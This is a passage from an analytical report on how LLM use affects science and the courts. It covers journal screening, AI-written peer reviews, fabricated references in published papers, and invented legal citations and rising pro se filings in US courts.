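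### A filter that works at a higher cost

So far the journal's screening seems to be working. Almost all of the articles it publishes have abstracts with AI scores below 15%, and its editors are rejecting most of the papers they judge weak, often before a referee reads them. If the rise in submissions had overwhelmed the editors, AI-heavy papers would have been accepted at closer to the normal rate.

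*Organization Science* responded to the increase in manuscripts by raising the number of deputy editors, who do the first screening, from six to eleven, and the number of active senior editors from about 30 to about 60. In terms of Ma's condition, the journal's capacity for checking grew along with the number of items to check. The average load on each deputy editor and referee stayed about the same, although some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. They are volunteers, and most of the extra hours go into papers that nobody will publish. A prestigious journal can probably double its editors once, but it is much less clear whether it could do so again, or whether a less prestigious journal could do it at all.

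Editors at a journal like this one can reject a paper because it is uninteresting or adds too little to theory, even if its evidence holds up. Nobody has re-analysed the rejected papers to find out how many were unsound.

Authors can send a rejected paper to other journals, and an editor at each one has to read it. Gartenberg and colleagues searched for manuscripts that their journal had rejected and found that most had not yet appeared anywhere. Of the 412 with AI scores above 70%, 1.9% (about eight papers) had been published in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those with the lowest scores. With so few papers, the difference could easily be due to chance. None of the manuscripts with scores above 70% had appeared in a selective journal.

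Referees have started using LLMs as well. By early 2026, more than 30% of the journal's reports showed some AI writing. The editors compared reports on the same manuscript and adjusted for each referee's usual habits. Reports with more AI writing were much harder to read, and they used more words about theory and fewer about data. Word counts are a rough measure of what a referee paid attention to, but a shift away from data would matter because referees need to examine the data to judge whether the evidence supports the claims.

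These reports had no detectable effect on which papers the journal rejected. Gartenberg and colleagues suspect that editors ignore them and rely on their own judgment or on the other referees. That protects the journal's decisions, but a paper can then have the usual number of reports even though fewer people have really examined it.

### Why most features of papers look unchanged

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against a large change in science. The researchers analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. For each feature they measured, they fitted a trend line that could change slope in 2022 and tested whether it did.

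Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged in use after 2022, 199 declined, and another 71 rose and then fell, including "delve", which became notorious as a sign of ChatGPT. But the trend in the variety of words within a paper did not change significantly in any of the five fields, and the share of scientific terms kept rising in all of them. If LLMs had filled papers with vague padding, that share should have fallen.

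The researchers also measured how much papers differ in subject by comparing the terms used in randomly chosen pairs. Computer science papers have been growing more alike at a steady pace since well before ChatGPT. Health and life sciences papers appeared to converge faster after 2022, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed standard phrases about licences, funding and ethics approval. The layout of computer science papers was also becoming more uniform long before LLMs arrived.

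*Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. In 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024, the team found a clear turning point in 2024, when words became longer and sentences simpler. The change was larger among authors in countries such as China and Japan. When the team had several LLMs polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese researchers had written in 2020, the same changes appeared, which makes LLMs a likely cause.

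The two results measure mostly different things. Lin and colleagues found that words got longer and denser in content, but their comparison of Chinese authors with British and American ones showed no significant effect on the *variety* of words, which is what Bekkerman and colleagues measured. Abstracts can also become harder to read while their sentences get shorter, because their words get longer. In the Flesch formula, going from 25 words per sentence and 2.0 syllables per word to 23 words and 2.1 syllables lowers the score from about 12 to about 6.

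None of this conflicts with the findings on submissions, because Bekkerman and colleagues did not measure whether results are true. A paper with an invented dataset can have normal vocabulary, layout and number of tables. If the 1,000 extra unsound manuscripts in the earlier screening example had covered the usual topics in the usual format, every trend in this study could have continued unchanged. Thinning could also leave the trends unchanged. The trends are therefore good evidence against the claim that LLMs have already made scientific papers vaguer or much narrower in topic, but very little evidence about the papers' reliability.

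*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) has a similar limit. It compares 69,209 published articles in health informatics and finds that the LLM-assisted ones cite related work more fully and have authors from more parts of the world. But it can't show what rejected manuscripts were like, because all of these articles had been accepted. The weak AI-heavy papers submitted to *Organization Science* are also hard to find among its published articles, because the editors screened them out.

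Bekkerman and colleagues acknowledge that they have one data point per year and only three after 2022, so they can put a limit on how much faster topics might be converging but can't rule out an acceleration. They also warn that LLMs could still weaken science's safeguards by flooding journals with superficial work.

The number of papers did start to grow faster. The annual number of computer science papers from North America in their collection rose by about 1,200 each year before 2023 and by about 3,500 each year afterwards. For papers from Asia, the yearly increase went from about 1,000 to about 4,500. Physics and mathematics papers from Asia also accelerated. Interest in AI must account for part of the rise in computer science, but referees in that field have far more to read whatever the cause.

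## Science: peer review under load, and errors in the published record

Referees outside *Organization Science* use LLMs too. Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which about half of some 1,600 scientists reported using AI to help with peer review. That could mean anything from correcting a report's grammar to submitting one that an LLM wrote entirely.

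### Reviews that an LLM wrote

The best-known count of AI-written peer reviews comes from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its referee reports. In 2025 Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University received reviews that seemed unusually wordy and asked for non-standard statistical analyses, so he offered a reward to anyone who would scan the conference for AI text. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, the detection company Pangram then screened all 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews submitted for the 2026 conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that LLMs wrote 15,899 of the reviews (21%) in full and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

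Pangram used a program that gives each text one of five labels, from "fully human-written" through three degrees of AI editing to "fully AI-generated". To measure its false alarm rate, the company also ran it on the conference's 2022 reviews, which referees wrote before ChatGPT existed. The program labelled about 1 in 1,000 of these as lightly AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated, so false alarms can explain very little of the 21%.

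But the 2022 reviews can't show how the program labels a review when the referee reads the paper, writes rough notes and has an LLM turn them into prose, because hardly anyone worked that way then. Some of the 15,899 reviews may contain a referee's own judgment in an LLM's words. Pangram also has a commercial interest in a high number, although it published its results for others to examine.

Emi thinks referees are letting LLMs judge papers as well as word the reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports average scores of about 4.1 for human reviews and 4.4 for fully AI-generated ones. Emi argues that if referees were only using LLMs to express their own opinions, the averages should be the same. But the referees who use LLMs may be more lenient or more hurried than the rest, and might have given higher scores anyway. The gap is also small. With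 four reviews per paper, replacing one human review with a generated one would raise the paper's average score by less than 0.1.

The loss of human readers probably matters more than the effect on scores. ICLR papers had about four reviews each. If the generated reviews were distributed at random, about 61% of papers would have at least one, and about 20% would have two or more.

Emi reports that generated reviews often contain requests for more ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed) much like those already in the paper, for a larger test set, or for more examples. A referee could make these requests of nearly any machine-learning paper without working out whether its results support its claims, which is the slow part of the job. These observations come from the company's own reading of the reviews, though. A proper test would be to plant known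 errors in papers and count how many each kind of review finds.

Human referees also get papers wrong. *HalluPeer* (2026), a study of false statements in peer reviews, ran a detector on 13,803 reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS conference that it treats as human-written. The researchers read 200 of the flagged passages and found real errors of the same types that LLMs make. Other flags were false alarms, where the referee had only quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper. Some of these referees may have used an LLM, since ChatGPT had been out for more than a year.

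According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, ICLR responded by warning referees that their own submissions may be rejected if their reviews contain false claims or signs of careless LLM use. Somebody still has to identify those reviews. Emi cites the economist Alex Imas, who points out that judging an AI review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper oneself.

### False references in accepted papers

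It is easier to measure whether anyone checked a paper's references. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers with a citation checker that their company sells and confirmed 100 false references in 51 of them, or about 1%. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in all, and each went to at least three referees, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

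Some of these needed no expertise to spot. One reference listed its authors as John Doe and Jane Smith, another as "Firstname Lastname", and several had preprint numbers ending in "XXXX". A single paper accounted for at least 13 of the 100. But the list also includes garbled references to real papers that a reader could still find, such as one that omits two authors and adds another.

Citations of nonexistent works increased quickly at conferences on language technology. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) analysed every paper from three of these conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 that cited at least one nonexistent work. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. Nature reports that one analysis of computer-science conferences found a potentially false reference in 2.6% of papers from 2025, up from about 0.3% in 2024.

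These counts depend on people checking what the software flags. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five tools on 104 references, of which 33 had something wrong with them. The tool that caught the most found 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, started with 464 suspicious references and could confirm only 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers. All 30 were in the most recent part of the collection.

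### How common false references are across the literature

Two audits cover whole literatures. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free online archive, and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers citing a non-existent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

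Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and preprints. They searched for each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real works never turn up in such a search, because the databases don't list them or because the software misreads the title. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until late 2022, so the researchers treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the rise above it:

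*estimated false share* = *unmatched share now* − *unmatched share before LLMs*.

This gives a rate for each collection but doesn't identify which references are false.

| Collection | References checked | Estimated false share, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (10% sample of papers) | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

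The two audits' estimates for biomedicine differ widely. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a false share of 0.27% means about one false reference for every seven papers. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* puts the highest monthly rate in Topaz's Lancet audit at about 57 false references per 10,000 papers, or one for every 175. Zhao and colleagues estimate that biomedical papers added 8,140 false references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in just over three years.

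Most of the gap probably comes from what each team could check. Topaz's team verified only references that carried a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers. That left out more than a fifth of the references, and invented papers are likely to be among those because they have no genuine identifier. Zhao and colleagues' method would instead count too many invented references if authors have begun to cite more real works that the databases miss. The true rate for biomedicine probably lies between the two. Both audits found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024.

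LLMs are the most likely cause of the increase. Zhao and colleagues found more false references in the arXiv subfields where authors used LLMs more, with a correlation of 0.44. But neither audit traces an individual reference to an LLM, and Badalova and Mayr note that the Lancet team also considered paper mills and deliberate manipulation as possible causes.

Most of the increase came from papers in which only a small part of the reference list was false. This is consistent with authors asking an LLM for references and not looking them all up. Affected papers also tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last-named authors had 62% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers.

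Screening removed few of the false references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, whose job doesn't include auditing reference lists. They also checked the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the false references were still there. Some of those counted as false may be real but poorly indexed works that a careful editor would rightly leave in. Among biomedical journals, the top tenth by impact had markedly lower rates of false references and the bottom tenth markedly higher ones, with no clear trend in between.

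### Authors rarely say they used an LLM

Editors and readers could better choose what to check in a paper if they knew what an LLM had done in it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; later published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI writing, and nearly all of these policies allowed it but required disclosure. He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76 of them, about 0.1%, disclosed in the methods or acknowledgments that AI had been used for writing.

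Many of the 75,172 papers were written without AI, so the 0.1% doesn't measure the share of AI users who didn't disclose it. He and Bu come closer with figures for the first quarter of 2025, when 0.43% of papers carried a disclosure and their estimate of AI content was about 40 times as high, or roughly 17%. They based the estimate on word patterns across large groups of papers, which can't distinguish text that AI generated from text whose grammar it polished. Some of the missing disclosures may concern help that authors didn't think worth mentioning.

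AI writing also grew as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Wang objected that this can't show the policies failed, because He and Bu didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, and some authors disclose AI use only in a cover letter or an online form. In *Reply to Wang*, He and Bu (2026) accept both limits but answer that a disclosure readers never see does nothing for public transparency. That is a fair answer with respect to readers, but an editor who has the cover letter may know more than the published paper shows.

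### Paper mills and formulaic papers

*How to fight fake papers*, a review of research on paper mills, describes a 2023 study that found 451 possible matches for papers whose authorships a Russian mill had advertised for sale. It also describes a 2018 scan of biomedical articles that found manipulated images in 6% of them, and in 22% of those with pictures of gel electrophoresis, a common laboratory method for separating molecules. Not every manipulated image comes from a mill, but these figures show that fabricated evidence was already getting past referees in 2018.

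Nobody has a reliable count of fake papers. Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025), in *Fake publications in biomedical science*, tried to estimate the number in biomedicine. They sent questionnaires to authors, used the answers to derive simple warning signs, and tested those signs on a sample of 17,120 publications. They say that paper mills now use AI to produce papers in large numbers. But a warning sign only marks a paper as potentially fake, so any estimate made this way depends on how many honest papers show the same signs.

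Formulaic papers built on public datasets are a different problem, because the data are real. Suppose a national health survey records 50 habits and 20 diseases. An author can test all 1,000 pairs of habit and disease. Even if no pair were connected, about 50 would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance, and each could become a paper. An LLM can write all 50 from the same template. A referee who sees one of them can't know about the 950 tests that found nothing.

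Surveys of existing research also follow a formula and need no new results. Ma reports that in October 2025 arXiv's computer-science section stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because generative AI had made surveys so quick to write.

AI Scientist-v2, an LLM-based system, can carry a research project through to a finished manuscript without human help. Its developers report that one of its papers scored above the average acceptance threshold at an ICLR workshop. Ma takes this as a sign that checking has become the bottleneck. One case shows that such a manuscript can pass review, but not how often, and workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference. The score also doesn't show that the referees made a mistake, because the paper's result may have been correct.

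### What would expose each kind of error

A paper with a false reference may still report a sound result, but the reference wastes the time of anyone who tries to follow it up and leaves one sentence without support. It can also be a warning about the rest of the paper. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of false references found in accepted ones, and the moderators rejected them mostly for other reasons. Columbia Nursing describes one medical paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fake.

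Anyone can expose a false reference within minutes by looking it up, even years later, but few people look, and publishers have been slow to act when someone does. At the time of the Lancet team's audit, publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise responded to 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. Many of the papers were less than two years old, so that share may fall. Other authors also copy the false references, and Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of non-existent works because several papers cite them. A quick search may then suggest that such a work is real.

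Real references that don't support the sentence citing them are harder to catch than invented titles. Zhao and colleagues think such references are also more common, but their method can't count them.

An unsound result comes to light sooner if other researchers use it. If a machine-learning paper claims that a new method improves accuracy, others may try it within months and find that it doesn't help. A false link between a habit and a disease could survive much longer, because few people have a reason to test it again. Doctors might never act on it, but it would still turn up in literature searches and take up readers' time. LLMs probably make the most difference with results like this, which are rarely retested, because weak results now take little effort to write up.

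Invented data are the hardest to catch from the paper alone, because a careful forger can make the numbers consistent. A failed replication doesn't prove fraud, since the cause might be a difference in materials or technique. Investigators often rely on evidence from outside the text, such as the Russian mill's advertisements for authorship. At a psychology journal, the clue was that different referees always submitted their reports on the suspect papers at the same time. LLMs don't remove clues like these, but they can give each fake paper new wording, which makes it harder to find by searching for copied text.

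People continue to rely on fake papers after retraction. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg’s Archives of Pharmacology* found that other papers cited each fake paper an average of 4.3 times before its retraction and another 4.1 times between then and October 2023. Some of the later citations may come from authors who had finished writing before the retraction.

Fake results can also reach doctors and officials who never see the original papers, because they often rely on systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* classes 17 of 299 reviews in the life sciences as heavily contaminated because they cited paper-mill articles three or more times. One review cited 13 paper-mill articles that journals had already retracted or retracted later. Another, which cited at least five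 paper-mill articles, is among the sources for a United States federal rule that added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. The fake papers may not have influenced the decision. The government published the rule in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, so those papers were almost certainly written without ChatGPT.

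## Courts: invented authorities and more filings

A false reference can remain in a scientific paper for years because nobody in particular has a reason to look it up. In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer has a reason to check, so courts should catch invented references more often than journals do, at least when both sides can afford the work.

### How a court checks a filing

A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for it even if an LLM drafted it. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) quotes Carla Wale, who directs a university law library, as saying that lawyers must read the cases an AI tool suggests before citing them. If the opposing lawyer or the judge finds a false citation, the judge can sanction the lawyer who filed it. Sanctions include fines, orders to pay the other side's costs, and suspension from practice.

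The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin describes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his public database of such decisions. Two New York lawyers with an injury claim against an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, imposed a $5,000 penalty and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

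Judges sometimes find the errors themselves. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Judge Jerry Edwards Jr of Louisiana found seven false or misrepresented quotations while reading a motion. A law clerk had already warned the lawyer about other invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Edwards fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of the motion.

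Self-interest does not always lead lawyers to catch an opponent's fake citations. In a Mississippi case, lawyers on both sides filed AI-assisted briefs that cited non-existent decisions. The judge fined four of them a total of $8,000 and barred two from her district for two years. Judges have also started to rebuke lawyers who fail to notice the other side's fake citations, according to an ABA Journal report that Currier (2026) quotes.

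### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, up from 1,455 in mid-May. An entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material an AI invented. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

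It is also not a count of fabrications. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why the true number is probably much larger. Nobody spots many of the fabrications, judges don't mention many of those that somebody does spot, and most rulings come from state trial courts, whose decisions rarely reach the databases that Charlotin and others can search. In symbols,

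*E* = *F* × *d* × *w* × *p*,

where *E* is the number of entries, *F* the number of filings with invented material, *d* the share that somebody detects, *w* the share of those that a judge writes about, and *p* the share of those decisions that Charlotin finds. If there were 10,000 such filings and each share were one half, the database would have 1,250 entries. A rise in *E* could mean that people are filing more inventions or that opponents and judges have become better at catching them.

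Most of the American entries involve pro se litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 entries from the United States, 885 involving pro se litigants and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

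In most of the lawyers' entries, the tool that produced the error is unknown. ChatGPT is the most common among those that name one, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. These products usually retrieve real legal documents before answering, which reduces invention but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in leading legal research tools.

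Judges took professional action, beyond a warning or a fine, in 116 of the 587 lawyers' cases. Vaquill found a sum of money in 158 of the cases, with a median of $3,000. Some of these sums include the other side's legal fees. The largest, $110,204, came from an Oregon dispute in which the lawyers had deleted the fake cases from a brief but kept the statements of law that rested on them. The judge called this a cover-up. How the lawyer behaved afterwards often mattered. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

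People without lawyers usually face milder penalties. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges had dealt with false material in at least 13 cases over a year, six of them involving pro se litigants, and had not imposed large fines on those litigants. Leniency seems fair when a litigant didn't know that a chatbot can invent a precedent, but it also means that sanctions do least to deter the group that appears most often in the database.

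These numbers are small compared with the courts' caseload. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 American entries with roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, or one in about 41,000. That ratio understates the problem because it counts only fabrications that a judge wrote about and Charlotin found, out of a total that includes millions of cases in which nobody filed a legal argument worth checking.

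### Whether the numbers have peaked

Charlotin told Robert that hallucinations are not a major problem, and his counts for 2026 have been falling. Other reports say the problem is still accelerating. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) notes that the database held 574 American cases from the first half of 2026, more than the 526 from all of 2025.

Both can be right, because a comparison of years hides what happened within them. The quarterly counts, which cover all countries, are:

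| Quarter of 2026 | Cases in the database on 23 November |
|---|---|
| January–March | 462 |
| April–June | 435 |
| July–September | 376 |
| October–23 November | 117 |

These add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Even if all 944 dated from 2025, that year would have averaged only 236 per quarter. So the third quarter of 2026 was well below the first but still far above the 2025 average, and the annual total will rise even if the peak has passed.

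The timing of earlier statements fits this pattern. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote in its *Fletcher* ruling that the problem "shows no sign of abating", and in April Charlotin told KIOS that the rate was still increasing. Both statements came during or just after what now looks like the highest quarter. By late October, *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) was reporting two quarters of decline.

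The decline is less certain than it looks in the table, because decisions reach the database late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin has since added more than 230 cases from before 2026, an increase of about a third. Robert reported the July–September count nearly two months after the quarter ended, so it should be more complete than the December total was, but late additions of 23% would bring it level with the January–March count, which may also grow a little. The count for October and November is too recent to mean much.

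Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gives reason to doubt this. It found that free and low-cost models, which people without lawyers tend to use, are probably not inventing less legal material than before. If better tools explain the decline, it should be steeper among lawyers who pay for them than among people without lawyers, and the database contains enough information to test this.

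Judges may also be writing about fabrications less often now that these are familiar, which would lower *w* without any change in *F*. The quarterly figures are good evidence that the rapid growth of 2025 has stopped, but weaker evidence that people are filing fewer fabrications.

### When the judge's own ruling is wrong

Some invented material has appeared in court orders. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a Mississippi lawsuit over limits on teaching about diversity in public schools. The federal judge issued an order temporarily blocking the law. The order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, named the wrong parties, quoted passages that were not in the legislation, and relied on declarations from people who did not exist.

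The judge said that a law clerk had used an AI tool and that the draft should never have gone onto the docket, but called the errors clerical. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, and in October 2026 it threw out the later injunction and sent the case to a different judge. In Oklahoma, a state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that one of his orders cited two non-existent cases.

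Two examples can't show how common this is, but they matter because a ruling takes effect at once and other lawyers may cite it, whereas a brief is only an attempt to persuade the judge. After the judge has signed, the remaining check is for a party to object or appeal, and a party without a lawyer may do neither. An invented case can also spread through rulings that condemn it, because the judge often has to name it. UNC Law Library describes how legal research services have had to decide how to display these nonexistent authorities.

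### More cases from people without lawyers

A complaint that cites only real cases still takes up a court's time. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied records of more than 4.5 million civil cases in United States federal courts since 2005, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases had at least one side without a lawyer, but the share then rose quickly.

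| Federal fiscal year | Pro se cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (yearly average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Nearly all of the increase came from people who chose to sue. The number of people suing without a lawyer almost doubled, while the number defending themselves without one fell slightly.

Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, which record the motions, responses, orders, hearing dates and other events in a case. For each court, they added up the entries that pro se cases generated in their first 180 days and compared the total with the court's average before ChatGPT. The total was 64% higher on average from late 2022 to mid-2025, and 158% higher in the second quarter of 2025, the most recent quarter they could observe in full. The 158% figure is a better guide to the load on courts in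 mid-2025, because the 64% average includes early quarters in which little had changed.

The 158% increase reflects both more pro se cases and more entries in each. Entries per pro se case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of pro se cases per court must have risen by about 87% (2.58 / 1.38 ≈ 1.87).

Docket entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers on both sides, from 18.2 to 22.5. Because these cases are far more numerous, they may account for more of the extra work than pro se cases do. If pro se cases made up 11% of the total before ChatGPT and the number of other cases stayed flat, courts in mid-2025 were handling about 37% more early docket entries than before, with about 21 percentage points coming from cases with lawyers and 16 from pro se cases. This is a rough calculation, and a docket entry can be anything from a one-line scheduling notice to a long motion.

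Only Congress can add federal judges, and it has added few in decades. Yet pro se cases didn't slow down. The share that finished within 180 days stayed within its normal range. Judges and their staff may be working longer hours, or LLM-drafted filings may be quicker to deal with because they are clearer. Each filing may also be getting less attention, which would be thinning. The records don't include how long anyone spent reading, so they don't show which of these explanations is correct.

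Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts, but their study did not measure it. State courts handle over 90% of American cases and have simpler rules and lower fees than federal courts.

### How much of the rise LLMs explain

Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect. Everyone in the country got access to the same chatbots at once, so there is no comparison group of courts without LLMs.

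The timing suggests that chatbots may have contributed to the rise in pro se filings. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, which used the same federal records for about 2.8 million cases, found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 3 points a year afterwards. The share did not clearly jump at the release, but one would expect a gradual acceleration as more people learned what a chatbot could do for them. All but six states also had more pro se filings in fiscal 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

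A change in federal policy could also give people across the country a reason to sue, but it should increase cases with lawyers too. Shah and Levy's totals imply that those cases were only about 7% above their earlier average in 2025, compared with 79% for pro se cases. A policy change could still explain the difference if the people with a new grievance are the ones who can't find or afford a lawyer.

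Shah and Levy put more weight on which kinds of case grew. They split case types into "simple" ones, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and "complex" ones, such as patents and product liability. The pro se share rose sharply among the simple cases and hardly at all among the complex ones, which is what we would expect if LLMs mainly help people draft complaints. However, they defined a type as simple if many people already filed such cases without a lawyer. If pro se filings doubled in every type, one that started with a 30% pro se share would gain many more percentage points than one that started at 4%.

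The docket figures suggest that something like this happened. The number of pro se cases per court (entries per court divided by entries per case) rose by about 88% for simple case types and 80% for complex ones. The two groups differ more clearly in entries per pro se case, which rose by 48% for simple types and only about 1% for complex ones. This fits the idea that LLMs make routine motions easier to write.

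The most direct evidence comes from the text of the complaints. Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through the detector Pangram. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023. The flagged share was only 1% for 2023 and 3.5% for 2024, but it tripled to 10.5% the year after and reached 18% in the sample from early 2026. Because each year's sample has only 200 complaints, the share it would flag among all complaints from early 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and underrepresents those by people without lawyers, so the share among pro se complaints may be higher. Pangram flagged complaints in which it detected some sign of AI text, so an LLM may have written only part of some of them.

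Cohen-Sasson looked only at complaints by people without lawyers, in civil rights cases and a broad group of cases under other federal statutes. He built a measure of AI drafting from three features of the wording and set its threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT. Among complaints that didn't use a court's standard form, 13.9% were AI-drafted by this measure, after subtracting the rate at which it wrongly flagged older, human-written ones.

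That is less than we would expect if LLMs had written every additional complaint. By Cohen-Sasson's count, plaintiffs without lawyers filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it, so the extra cases make up about 35% of the later total. Some people who used an LLM would also have sued without one. Either the measure misses a lot of AI help, or other causes contributed to the rise. The measure probably does miss a lot, since someone can ask a chatbot whether they have a case and how to file it, then fill in the court's form in their own words. LLMs have very likely increased the number of lawsuits, but nobody knows whether they account for a third of the rise or nearly all of it.

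### What the new plaintiffs gain

The best argument for welcoming these cases is that the difficulty of drafting a complaint kept out people with good claims. Few people can write a federal complaint unaided, and many can't pay someone to do it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes, points out that most Americans can't afford a lawyer, and says it is a scandal that AI tools have failed so many who turned to them instead. A New York appeals court, in a ruling that NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* discusses, wrote that generative AI promotes access to justice, but that opponents and judges may spend countless hours sorting fact from fiction when nobody has checked the results.

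Shah and Levy found little sign that results got worse once drafting took less effort, as they should have if that effort had mainly kept out weak claims. Among pro se cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% after. Settlements went from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Because the number of cases roughly doubled, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of those plaintiffs presumably got something they were owed and would never have asked for. Others may have got a small payment because settling cost the defendant less than paying a lawyer to respond.

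Cohen-Sasson's comparison is less favourable to AI drafting. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the complaints he flagged as AI-drafted, compared with 53.6% of the others from the same period. The flagged cases also tended to end at an earlier stage, and their plaintiffs were no more likely to win. The flagged complaints cited far more legal authority. A complaint can now look more like a lawyer's work without being any stronger, much as polished abstracts are no longer associated with better papers.

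The two studies are compatible. If roughly 14% of complaints are AI-drafted and judges dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point, which would be hard to see in Shah and Levy's figures.

The gap in dismissals also doesn't show that using an LLM hurts a plaintiff's chances. The flagged complaints came disproportionately from people who had not appeared before in Cohen-Sasson's sample, and newcomers may bring weaker claims or know less about procedure. Not adjusting for filing date could also overstate the gap. AI drafting became more common each year, so flagged cases are probably more recent, and the recent cases that have already ended are disproportionately those that ended quickly. For a newcomer, the fair comparison is with filing no complaint, and even with a 61% dismissal rate, many cases went further.

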